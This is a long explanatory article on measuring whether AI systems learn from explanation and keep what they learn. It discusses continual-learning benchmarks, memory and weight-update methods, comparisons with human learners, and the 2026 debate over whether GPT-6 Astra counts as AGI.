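Astra's learning was real despite its high price, because it needed few moves to work out each game. But a buyer who expects a system to learn hundreds of small tasks at work has to consider the cost of learning each one, and by that measure Astra was about 27 times as expensive as a person.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it wrote when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Most jobs are not like this. A new employee may get different responses to the same request on different days, and may never find out for certain whether she did something right.

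The games could also test learning from explanation if the tester wrote a manual for each one. Agno, a company that sells software for building AI agents, has tried something similar on the public games. It gave several models manuals written by GPT-5.6. With these, Grok 4.6 completed 168 of the 183 levels and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 106. These figures don't show how much either model learned from the manuals, because there are no results for the same two models playing without them. A tester who ran a model both with and without the manual could measure how many more levels it completed and how many moves the manual saved. People can play the games both ways too, so the tester could compare their gain with the model's.

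## Testing whether what was taught lasts

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar game within a session, but ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether it could still play that game in a new session a week later. One way to test for lasting learning is to give a system a long series of related tasks and measure how much the earlier ones help with the later ones. Two benchmarks of this kind, Continual Learning Bench and Continual Learning Exam, appeared in 2026.

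### Comparing a system with its reset copy

Snorkel AI released Continual Learning Bench in June with researchers at UC Berkeley and the University of Wisconsin-Madison. It has 301 tasks in six series, each with a hidden structure that a system can discover only through experience.

| Series | Tasks | What a system can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Poker | 120 | The habits of three types of opponent |
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Which channels exist, including silent ones |
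| Database questions | 40 | What the tables and columns mean |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across five studies |
| Software repairs | 19 | How two code projects work |
| Sales forecasts | 12 | Growth rates and price effects in three shops |

In the database series, a system answers questions about product reviews. The database's columns have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The system may run up to 15 searches before each answer, and a correct answer earns more if it took fewer searches. A system that remembers the layout may need only one. Halfway through, the designers change some of the tables, so the system also has to notice that part of what it learned is out of date.

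The researchers run every system in two ways. In one, it keeps its experience from task to task. In the other, they reset it after every task. For each task,

gain = reward with experience − reward after a reset.

A hard task is hard in both runs, so its difficulty largely cancels out.

In the radio series, for example, a system reports after each scan of a radio band which parts of the band, or channels, transmitters use. Transmitters can be silent for long periods, so a system that considers only the latest scan will miss many of them. The reward is the width of band that the system reports correctly, divided by the total width covered by the report, the true channels or both. If the true channels take up 100 MHz and the system correctly reports 60 MHz and nothing else, it earns 0.6.

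With all the earlier scans in its context, GPT-5.4 earned a total reward of 46.2 over the 90 scans, or 0.51 per scan. This was a gain of 26.4 over its reset copy, which earned about 19.8, or 0.22 per scan. To compare different series, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain the system could have made. The maximum reward is 90, so the largest possible gain over the reset copy was 70.2, and GPT-5.4 achieved 38% of it.

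This figure slightly understates how well it learned. The scoring counts all 13 channels from the start, but the narrow ones hardly transmit during the first 30 scans. Even a perfect learner couldn't report channels it had never seen, so no system could realistically score 90.

All twelve systems scored about 19.8 in this series after resets, presumably because without memory they could report only what the latest scan showed. The differences between them therefore come from how well they used their experience. A memory system called ACE gained only 0.02.

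### Plain context and memory systems

The simplest systems in the benchmark keep the whole record of earlier tasks in context. Others use a notepad that the model updates at each step, a memory store called Mem0, or ACE, which revises a "playbook" of lessons after every task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep one long conversation and compress it as it grows. The table shows the average gain across the six series, as a share of the possible gain.

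| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | Not tested | 20.2% | Not tested |
| ACE | Not tested | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | Not tested |

Sonnet 4.6 with plain context ranked first for both reward and gain, and GPT-5.4 with plain context came second for reward. The researchers conclude that plain context outperforms dedicated memory systems.

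The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the ranking. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched plain context on gain, though it earned less reward. Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better with a notepad than with plain context. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with plain context. Snorkel AI's online leaderboard gives slightly different figures, with GPT-5.4 gaining 22.4% using Mem0 and 18.9% using plain context. A safer conclusion is that the memory systems had no clear advantage over simply keeping everything in context.

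The researchers attribute this to stored memories often containing false generalisations and outdated beliefs. With plain context, the model still has the original evidence and can reconsider. But models can also overreact to recent results. In the sales series, one agent decided that its sales forecast for a bed frame in New York had been too high, so it forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After the next result, it decided that this was too low and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

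A system can have a high gain and still perform badly. In the patient survival series, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system but also the lowest reward. Its predictions were less accurate than predicting the average survival rate for every group of patients. Its gain was large only because its reset copy did even worse.

The researchers also divided each system's gain into two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first task after conditions change, when the system can rely only on what it learned earlier. "Plasticity" is the gain on later tasks, when the system has had feedback under the new conditions. GPT-5.4 with plain context showed almost no stability, so nearly all of its gain came from adapting to current conditions. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. The overall ranking is therefore not enough to judge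 whether a system's learning lasts.

In October 2026, the leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems. The newest were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, from March and April. It had no results for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon, and none for systems that change their weights.

### Five assignments in the same job

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) has results for some newer models. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a progression of five assignments in the same job.

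In one ladder, a team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent lists which later fixes affect the team's chip. It then uses the list to explain a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks the design's security and writes a notice of defects for customers.

An agent has to pass each level to reach the next, and levels it doesn't reach count as failures. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which averages 19 items at the first level and 37 at the fifth.

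Each system went through all the ladders in two separate runs. In the first, it had one submission per level and received no explanation if it failed. In the second, if it failed, it was told which category of requirement it had missed, but not the answer, and could revise and resubmit once. The model's weights stayed fixed, but the harness could keep notes and skills from one ladder to the next.

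| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a retry | Full ladders, with feedback and a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | 28 of 120 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | 23 of 120 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | 21 of 120 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3% | 33.7% | 19 of 120 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18.7% | 24.0% | 7 of 120 |

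The median improvement across 17 combinations of harness and model was 5.3 percentage points. Newer models weren't always better. Given the same harness, feedback and a retry, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 30.7% of levels, three percentage points less than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The ladder rule makes these scores lower than a simple pass rate would be. In its second run, Opus 5 attempted 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of those, or 76%. But 76% may overstate its ability, because it attempted the higher levels only on ladders where it had already done well.

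The improvement between the two runs doesn't measure retention, because a hint and a second attempt would help even a system that forgot everything afterwards. The paper acknowledges that measuring the value of knowledge kept between tasks would require another run, in which the tester resets the harness before each ladder.

Such a run still wouldn't show how much a system remembered within a ladder, because in 88 of the 120 ladders, later levels refer to files from earlier ones. An agent may be able to open an old file instead of remembering what it learned, as people often do at work.

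Continual Learning Bench measures how much models gain from experience, but it hasn't been run on the latest ones. Continual Learning Exam has been run on newer models, but it can't separate retention from other causes of success. Neither has a score for GPT-6 Astra, and neither shows which way of keeping a lesson works best over months or years.

### Keeping the whole record

The simplest way to make learning last is to keep the lesson in the context. The harness saves every task, answer and result, and gives the model the whole record each time, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter. The best measured result for this method on Continual Learning Bench is a 25.4% gain for Sonnet 4.6.

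But the benchmark's plain-context systems worked in one unbroken conversation, so this result doesn't show retention. To carry the learning into a new session, the harness would have to save the record and load it again. That works until the record outgrows the window. If a job produced 50,000 tokens a day, a window of a million tokens would be full after 20 working days, well short of the six months over which Patel's editor improves.

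A longer record also costs more because the model processes it again for each response, though caching reduces the cost. One run of Sonnet 4.6 through the six series cost about $30.

### Notes and skill files

A notepad is a shorter record, so it is easier to keep. The model writes down what seems important, and the harness adds the notes to the model's input at the next step. A person can read the notes and correct them. The disadvantage is that the model writes them before it receives the later tasks, so it may leave out something those tasks require.

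In the sales series, Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain of any system when it used a notepad. In poker, however, its notes seem to have made it play much worse. It won 115 big blinds (the standard betting unit) over 120 hands with its notes, while its reset copy won 317.

A model can also fail to use good notes. In the patient survival series, an agent with a notepad had seen relevant evidence in earlier studies. When a later study lacked some of the same measurements, the agent decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups didn't apply to that study and gave all 28 the same survival estimate.

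Skill files are a more organised kind of note. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as a reusable set of instructions, with any resources it needs and the conditions for using it. A skill file for the card game Corvo could contain the rules, a short program that scores a round, and an instruction to load the file whenever a user mentions the game.

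An agent can write such a file from its own experience. It selects useful records of past attempts, summarises them into lessons, then organises the lessons and packages them as instructions or programs. The agent Voyager, for example, keeps its successful attempts and builds programs from them. Programs make a procedure more reliable, but somebody has to test and update them. Zhou and colleagues also warn that an agent may not find a skill file when it needs it if the file is incomplete, and that a skill can stop working when something it depends on changes.

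ACE's playbook resembles a collection of skill files. In the software series, it helped GPT-5.4 earn the highest reward of any system, 11.6 out of 19, but only 1.6 of that was gain. Over all six series, ACE achieved 8.6% of the possible gain and cost about $63 per run, the most of any system. With Ctx2Skill, models write similar guides for themselves, but use them alongside the original text.

### Retrieval from a memory store

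When there are too many notes to fit in the context, a harness can keep them in a database and retrieve a few at a time. Mem0 automates this. After each step, it extracts facts worth keeping, and before the next step, it searches for the ten memories that seem most relevant and adds them to the context. The database can hold far more than the context window, and a person can inspect or delete its contents.

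But the model receives only the memories that the search finds. Suppose the store holds Corvo's rule about red cards and its rule about sevens as separate memories. If a user asks what to play after a red queen turns up, the search may find only the rule about red cards. The model could then play a seven because it seems like a useful low card, and lose.

With GPT-5.4, Mem0 had a gain of 12.9 in the database series, compared with 8.3 for plain context. But in the radio series its gain was 14.0, compared with 26.4 for plain context. One possible reason is that a question about a database may require only one or two facts, such as which table contains the prices, while a radio report requires the complete list of 13 channels. If each memory described one channel, ten memories could not cover them all.

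### Changing the weights

A lesson stored in the weights takes up no space in the context, and the model doesn't have to search for it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* adds that such learning may generalise beyond the case that produced it. The main danger of storing lessons this way is catastrophic forgetting.

New training can damage old skills because the same weights help with many different tasks. Consider a tiny network with two weights that computes

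answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Both weights are 1, so the network correctly answers 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it to answer 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects this answer, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now answers the new question correctly, but it answers 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would have given both correct answers, but training on the new example alone couldn't produce them.

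Research on neural networks showed this effect in 1989, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with new ones. In the tiny network, training on both examples would produce weights of 3 and −1. A system that learns from each user would have to keep suitable old examples and train on them repeatedly, which takes time and computing power.

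Test-time training changes some weights while the model is in use. The system trains on the material it receives, for example by learning to predict the next part of a text. Google's Titans design limits these changes to a small memory module, which updates when the input is surprising. In HOPE, a later Google model, some layers change quickly and others slowly.

HOPE did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google didn't test whether the model could acquire new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu told the publication Transformer that the method probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less".

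SEAL, from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), lets a model produce its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes an edit, such as a list of facts the passage implies, and then trains on that edit. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to write edits that improve its later answers.

The researchers also gave the model a stream of passages and let it make one edit after another. Its performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. *STABLE* (2025) checks each edit before it takes effect and rejects or weakens those that would cause too much forgetting. This protects old knowledge, but it may also prevent the model from learning something new.

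An outdated lesson is also harder to correct when it is stored in the weights. Suppose a family changes its rules for Corvo so that sevens win. The harness can replace one line if the rule is stored in notes, but in the weights the old rule and the new one may be mixed together.

A method called PLUME, from *Towards Evolving Context Parameterization for Large Language Models* (2026), tries to make the latest change stand out. A second network converts the history before the update into a set of weight changes, ΔW_old, and the full history into another set, ΔW_full. PLUME then combines them as

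α ΔW_full + β(ΔW_full − ΔW_old).

The first term keeps everything the family said about the game, and the second gives extra weight to the new rule about sevens. The numbers α and β set the balance between them.

Learning can also be lost when a company replaces its model, because weight changes made for one model usually don't fit another. Written notes avoid this problem because any model can read them. *RPMem* (2026) tries to solve the problem by separating long-term memory from the model that uses it. Its experiments with five models support the idea that a memory can remain usable after the original model is replaced.

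The model described earlier that edited its own weights improved by 6.6 points on new mathematics problems, but its gains didn't accumulate, so this result doesn't measure retention. No system that changes its weights has been tested on either continual learning benchmark, so their results can't show whether changing weights works better than using notes.

A system could combine methods by keeping today's conversation in the context, putting facts in a searchable store and gradually training stable skills into the weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares changes to the context with changes to the weights. Its findings suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use saved experience. If so, training the weights could make a system's notes more useful instead of replacing them.

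### Judging the model or the whole system

Suppose a service learns the game Corvo on Monday, saves a note and plays well in a new conversation on Tuesday. The service has retained the game, but the model inside it hasn't changed. A judge has to decide whether the test is of the service or the model.

Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, partly because developers often don't disclose how a system works and its parts may be hard to separate. Testing the model alone also wouldn't show how the product behaves when people use it. The researchers add that the human brain has specialised parts too.

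They concede that this approach awkwardly makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Continual Learning Exam reports that, with feedback and a retry, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 27.3% of levels with the Hermes-Agent harness but only 10.0% with OpenClaw. Both scores describe systems that someone could use, but neither measures DeepSeek V4 Pro alone.

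Transformer takes the opposing view that a note is not a skill, because learning means changing the weights. This definition rules out every system with fixed weights, however well it performs. A test can't settle whether the definition is right, but it can check for the practical disadvantages of notes. After teaching a service Corvo, the tester could ask it to play without reminding it to look up the rules. The tester could also teach it a related game and see whether knowing Corvo helps it learn faster. A service that does well on both has more than a written reminder, even if its weights haven't changed.

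The calculator comparison is also flawed because a calculator contains skills that other people built into it. A memory store that was empty before the lesson is more like a blank notebook, which contains only what its owner writes in it. If engineers had already filled the store with advice about the test, the system would be relying on their preparation. One online platform offers more than 700,000 skill files, so a tester should inspect what a system has stored before teaching it anything.

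If a judge cares about what a system can do, the system should be allowed to pass by relying on notes or a memory store, provided that it created or saved them as a result of the teaching and can use them without help. The verdict should name the whole service and its memory settings, because it wouldn't apply to the same model in another product.

A judge can also find out where the lesson is stored. Suppose a tester teaches a service Corvo on Monday and runs four tests in new conversations, with these results:

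| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| An untaught copy | 30% |
| The taught copy on Tuesday | 75% |
| The taught copy after the tester deletes its store | 31% |
| The taught copy, with its store, after learning 50 other games | 60% |

On Tuesday, the service scores 45 points higher than the untaught copy. Almost all of this gain disappears without the store, so the model itself has retained very little. In the last result, the service loses a third of the gain after learning many other things. Hendrycks and colleagues, who gave GPT-5 no points for long-term memory storage, would need the Tuesday result. Someone choosing a system for Patel's editing job would care more about the last result.

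If the service had changed its weights instead, the score could stay high after the tester deleted the store. The tester would also need to check whether older abilities had changed, by comparing how well the service played ordinary card games before and after learning Corvo.

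## Setting the human standard

A service that scores 75% at Corvo the day after a lesson has retained something, but whether 75% is a good score depends on how well people would do after the same lesson. Any definition that compares AGI with humans therefore needs a human score. That score depends on whom the tester recruits and what they measure, and these choices can change whether the service meets the definition.

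### How people learn from instructions

People can often do a simple new task correctly on the first attempt once somebody tells them the rule. Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012) review research on this ability in *Rapid instructed task learning* and give the example of checkers. Without instructions, a beginner would have to try moves, and even guess the goal of the game, until a teacher rewarded a valid move.

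*Prefrontal Dynamics Underlying Rapid Instructed Task Learning Reverse with Practice* (Cole, Bagic and colleagues, 2010) first reported an experiment in which each task combined three rules of different kinds. In one task, participants decided whether each of two words named something sweet, then pressed a button with the left index finger if the two answers matched or the left middle finger if they differed. For "grape" and "apple", the correct response was the left index finger. With four rules of each kind, the researchers could make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 tasks from 12 rules.

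People were about 90% correct the first time they did a task. Someone who remembered only which hand to use would have scored about 50% by guessing. Macaque monkeys in another study needed 20 trials to reach 90% on simpler tasks, linking pictures to eye movements. The monkeys had also spent months learning the general procedure, which took people seconds or minutes.

The rules were simple and familiar, and only the combinations were new. A model that learns Corvo from familiar ideas about cards is doing something similar. The experiment doesn't show that people can learn a game with no familiar parts on their first attempt, so it gives no reason to demand that a model do so.

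First attempts are also slower and less reliable than later ones. *A role for proactive control in rapid instructed task learning* compared 60 new tasks with 4 practised ones that used the same rules, and people did clearly worse on the new ones. In *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials*, Ruge, Schäfer and colleagues (2019) told people which button to press for each of 4 or 10 words. People got faster and made fewer mistakes over the first four uses of each rule, but even on the fourth use, those given 10 rules were slower and less accurate than those given 4. *Learning through instructions vs. learning through practice* describes a theory in which a brain system that learns quickly but acts slowly guides a second system that learns slowly but acts fast.

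Some skills can't be learned from instructions alone. Cole, Laurent and Stocco note that nobody can describe a professional tennis backhand well enough for a beginner to copy it at once. They also describe patients with damage to the front of the brain who seemed to understand and remember instructions but couldn't carry them out. A tester should therefore have a model apply a rule, because even a person who can recite a rule may be unable to follow it.

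The same review describes H.M., a patient with severe amnesia who could follow the rules of a new drawing task even though he couldn't store them in long-term memory. His case supports testing retention separately from the ability to learn from an explanation.

### Which people to test

Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol with three stages. Testers first run the AI system on private tasks for each mental faculty, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to finishing high school in the United States). Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

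Under this protocol, a system that beats the median person in learning but not in memory has a significant weakness. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The true share is probably larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Chen and colleagues object to asking more of a machine than of an individual person, and they could fairly raise that objection here.

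Psychology experiments rarely use such a broad sample. The first experiment in *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty* (Chai, Palenciano and colleagues, 2025) had 60 participants, all first-year psychology students, with a mean age of 19. The researchers excluded nine of them under rules set in advance, including a minimum accuracy. Such exclusions make sense in a study of how people prepare for new tasks, because careless participants add noise. But a tester who removes the lowest human scores and keeps all of the model's scores makes the human standard harder to reach.

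A tester needs about 300 people to show that a system is above the 99th percentile by having it beat everyone in the sample. With fewer, a system slightly below that level would have more than a 5% chance of beating them all. Only one person studied each of the Kalamang and Camlang books, so their results show that a person can learn from those books, but not how well a typical person would do.

A test of learning should compare the AI system with people who also start without the skill and have enough background to follow the lesson. Skilled workers are a more natural comparison for a test based on jobs, because an employer wants to know whether the system can replace one. But they already have the skill, so a system that does worse than a skilled claims handler after a day's training may still have learned more that day than a new employee would have.

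### What to keep equal

Burnell and colleagues propose giving people the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools as the system gets. If the system can search the internet or run code, the people should be able to as well.

A model usually has the rules in its context when it answers, while a person who has put the rulebook away has to remember them. In a second experiment, Ruge and colleagues left a cue to the correct button on the screen for some sets of words. People were faster and more accurate with the cue, even after eight uses. The cue gave the answer directly, so it helped more than a rulebook would. Still, a fair test of learning from explanation should let people keep the rulebook open or remove the rules from the model's context.

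Giving a person and a model the same amount of time doesn't give them an equal chance to study. In an hour, a person may read a 100-page handbook once, while a model can process it many times. A tester could instead let both study until they are ready and record how long each takes. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately from ability, since a system that fixes a programming error in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

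### What to count

Suppose a person and a model each read a handbook on an insurer's invented rules for claims. They then practise on up to 200 claims, with corrections. The tester scores them on new claims at four points:

| Practice claims completed | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 75% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |
| 50 | 92% | 90% |
| 200 | 93% | 97% |

Each practice claim takes the person 12 minutes, at $30 an hour. It takes the model one minute and costs $2. The same results then produce different winners:

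| What the tester counts | Person | Model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score after reading only | 60% | 75% | Model |
| Practice claims needed to reach 90% | 10 | 50 | Person |
| Practice time needed to reach 90% | 2 hours | 50 minutes | Model |
| Practice cost of reaching 90% | $60 | $100 | Person |
| Score after 200 claims | 93% | 97% | Model |
| Cost of all 200 practice claims | $1,200 | $400 | Model |

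None of these counts shows the gain from the handbook, because the tester didn't test the person or the model before they read it.

The right measure depends on the definition of artificial general intelligence. Chollet advises fixing a skill level and comparing the experience needed to reach it, which here means comparing the number of practice claims. An employer may care more about cost or the final score. If the definition requires learning from explanation, the most important measure is how much the handbook improves performance. The tester should choose the measure before seeing the results, because otherwise it will be easy to pick one that favours either side.

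Real experiments can also produce reversals like this. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested models on a task in which the learner chooses what to practise. In a version with made-up words, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time during learning but only 25% of the time on test questions of the same kind. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 59% of the time during learning and 96% on the test, so ranking the two models by their successes during practice would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 had repeated its previous goal 99% of the time, so it probably practised one thing very well and learned little else.

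### People and models on the same tasks

In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had students and language models play Twenty Questions repeatedly. The player had to find a secret word from a fixed list of 157 by asking yes-or-no questions, and scored more for finding it sooner. A player who could halve the remaining words with every question would need at most eight questions to identify the word. Because the list stayed the same, players could learn which questions divided it well.

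The models kept a written strategy and revised it as they gained experience. In a separate test with 32 games per condition, a strategy based on five earlier games raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.264 to 0.281. Under the usual formula for such scores, that is like finding the word on the 11th question instead of the 13th. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 improved by similar amounts. Over 50 games, Claude gained most in the first five, while DeepSeek got worse after the fifth game.

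Eight students each played 20 games. All of them averaged a higher score than Claude, and some came close to the best possible score. The researchers saw improvement after one game and concluded that people learn faster from experience than the models did.

The averages alone don't establish this, because they combine how well someone played at first with how much they improved. A student who started well and learned nothing could have finished ahead of Claude. Each model also got its answers from a copy of itself, so a mistaken answer could have misled it. And eight students are a small sample. Even if only 69% of students could beat Claude, all eight would have about a 5% chance of doing so.

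The study also includes a small test of learning from explanation, in which the researchers gave the models a strategy written by a person. GPT-4o scored 0.271 with this strategy and 0.256 with one from its own experience. DeepSeek did about equally well with either, and Claude did slightly worse with the human strategy than with none. The models could use advice only some of the time. All of them date from 2024 or early 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's own context features needed fewer moves than the typical successful player.

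A newer study is closer to ordinary teaching. *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026) gave AI agents and people tutorial videos, then tested both on the same new questions. Both improved as they watched more videos, but the agents remained less accurate. The tutorials explained the same material in different styles, but people often needed only one good video. The human comparison was very small, and the paper doesn't present it as an estimate of how people in general would do.

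People don't always outperform machines at learning new games. *Language and Experience* (2025) compared people with a computational model of social learning, not a commercial chatbot, on ten new games. Each player had ten lives per game. The median person solved nine games, and the model solved all ten. In one game that required quick planning to protect allies, the model completed a median of four levels, while people completed a median of zero.

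In another game, players had to find out what happened when they combined objects. About a quarter of the people tested the combinations systematically and learned as efficiently as the model, while 40% made little progress. A single average would describe neither group well, which is a reason to report the whole range of human scores, as Burnell and colleagues propose, instead of only a median.

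### Training the candidate for a job

In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which includes teaching. In the original Turing Test, a computer tries to convince a judge in a text conversation that it is a person. Ng's test, described in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), replaces the conversation with several days of work. The candidate, a person or an AI system, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. The judge might train the candidate as a call centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

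The judge can choose any job and doesn't reveal it in advance, so developers can't prepare for a known set of questions. The test can also combine explanation, practice and retention, since a candidate may need Monday's training to answer a call on Wednesday. Few of the benchmarks described so far cover all three.

Running the test properly would be expensive. One job would provide little evidence of generality, so suppose the organisers chose ten, each lasting three days, and compared the system with five skilled people on each. The comparison group alone would work 150 person-days. The organisers would also need trainers, callers and raters. The raters should not know which candidate was the machine, so they might have to judge transcripts instead of recordings. Ng doesn't specify how close to a skilled worker's performance is close enough, so the organisers would have to decide.

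Ng reported no trial when he proposed the test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one since. He wrote that it would be good if every system failed, because this would reduce hype about AGI.

A pass would be good evidence that a system can do the jobs in the test, but not necessarily that it learned them during the test. Suppose skilled operators resolve 85% of calls and the trained AI system resolves 70%, so it fails. New employees with the same three days of training resolve 60%, so the system outperforms them. But if an untrained copy of the system resolves 65% and untrained employees resolve 20%, the training added 5 points for the system and 40 for the employees. The organisers would need all of these scores to tell whether the system had learned the job as well as a person would.

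## Judging the claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president and the head of Nvidia both suggested that AGI had arrived, but neither proposed a test. If AGI must be able to learn, one test is to ask how Astra can learn, whether it keeps what it learns and how it compares with people.

### The claims and the replies

On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, predicted to reporters that people will date the creation of AGI to about that time, and that "it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber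 skills improve* adds that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, using chips from Nvidia (The Next Web, 2026). Both companies profit from OpenAI's growth, which is a reason to ask for evidence but doesn't make the claim false. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Huang had also said in March that "AGI has already been achieved". Whatever he meant by AGI then, he made that claim without Astra's results.

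Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of current AI, answered within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him complaining that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that Marcus accepts Astra has made progress in areas such as programming but thinks it still falls short of conventional definitions of AGI. He referred to a list of ten varied tasks he wrote with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that Marcus estimated Astra might manage one or two.

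Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but now relies on a list that includes what Forrester considers superhuman feats. The warning is fair, since critics can also choose a convenient definition. But returning to the earlier definition wouldn't confirm Huang's claim, because its published scores stop at GPT-5, which got no points for long-term memory storage.

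ARC Prize, whose test produced Astra's most quoted score, declined to call the model AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

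Others think AGI arrived years before the announcement. Agüera y Arcas told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it arrived when machines began to have language. If he is right, Astra is an AGI, but so were much weaker models. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, sets a standard that most people would also fail. He wants a system that has read far less than a person but learns much better.

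### The AGI Society's assessment

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, published on 10 September 2026, observes that neither Huang nor Brockman specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It also states that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted, and it therefore compares Astra's results with a wide range of tests that researchers have proposed.

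These include Turing's conversation test, tests based on employment or university study, and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain. The society also considers the levels scheme of Morris and colleagues, measures of how long a task an AI system can complete, and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, is closer to a test of learning because it measures how well a system adapts to computer-generated environments.

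The society cites evidence from earlier GPT models, not Astra, for the tests by Turing and Lovelace's successors. Its direct evidence about Astra starts with ARC-AGI-3 and includes scores in mathematics, science, programming and computer use. The society accepts these results as evidence for several proposed components of general intelligence, but notes that Astra has not been tested directly on others.

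It also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had generated the proof, while Astra helped put it in a form a computer could check. The proof may show what OpenAI can build, but it isn't evidence that Astra could have found it.

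### One system, several verdicts

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition chosen. The paper sorts definitions into five families and applies them to a claim typical of 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks.

If AGI means beating people on a chosen set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra could qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match a well-educated adult across ten abilities. The systems they tested had serious gaps, so the claim fails under their definition. Both sides can use "well-educated adult" as the standard, agree on every score, and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

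The table adds evidence about Astra to the paper's verdicts on the older systems. The scores come from the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| What the definition counts | Verdict on the older systems | Evidence about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Can pass | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems |
| Replacing workers | Undecided | 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office work |
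| Depth and breadth of ability | "Emerging", below competent AGI | No level on the launch page |
| A full profile of mental abilities | Fails | No full profile on the launch page |
| Efficiency at learning new tasks | Fails | 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, plus the ARC-AGI-3 results |

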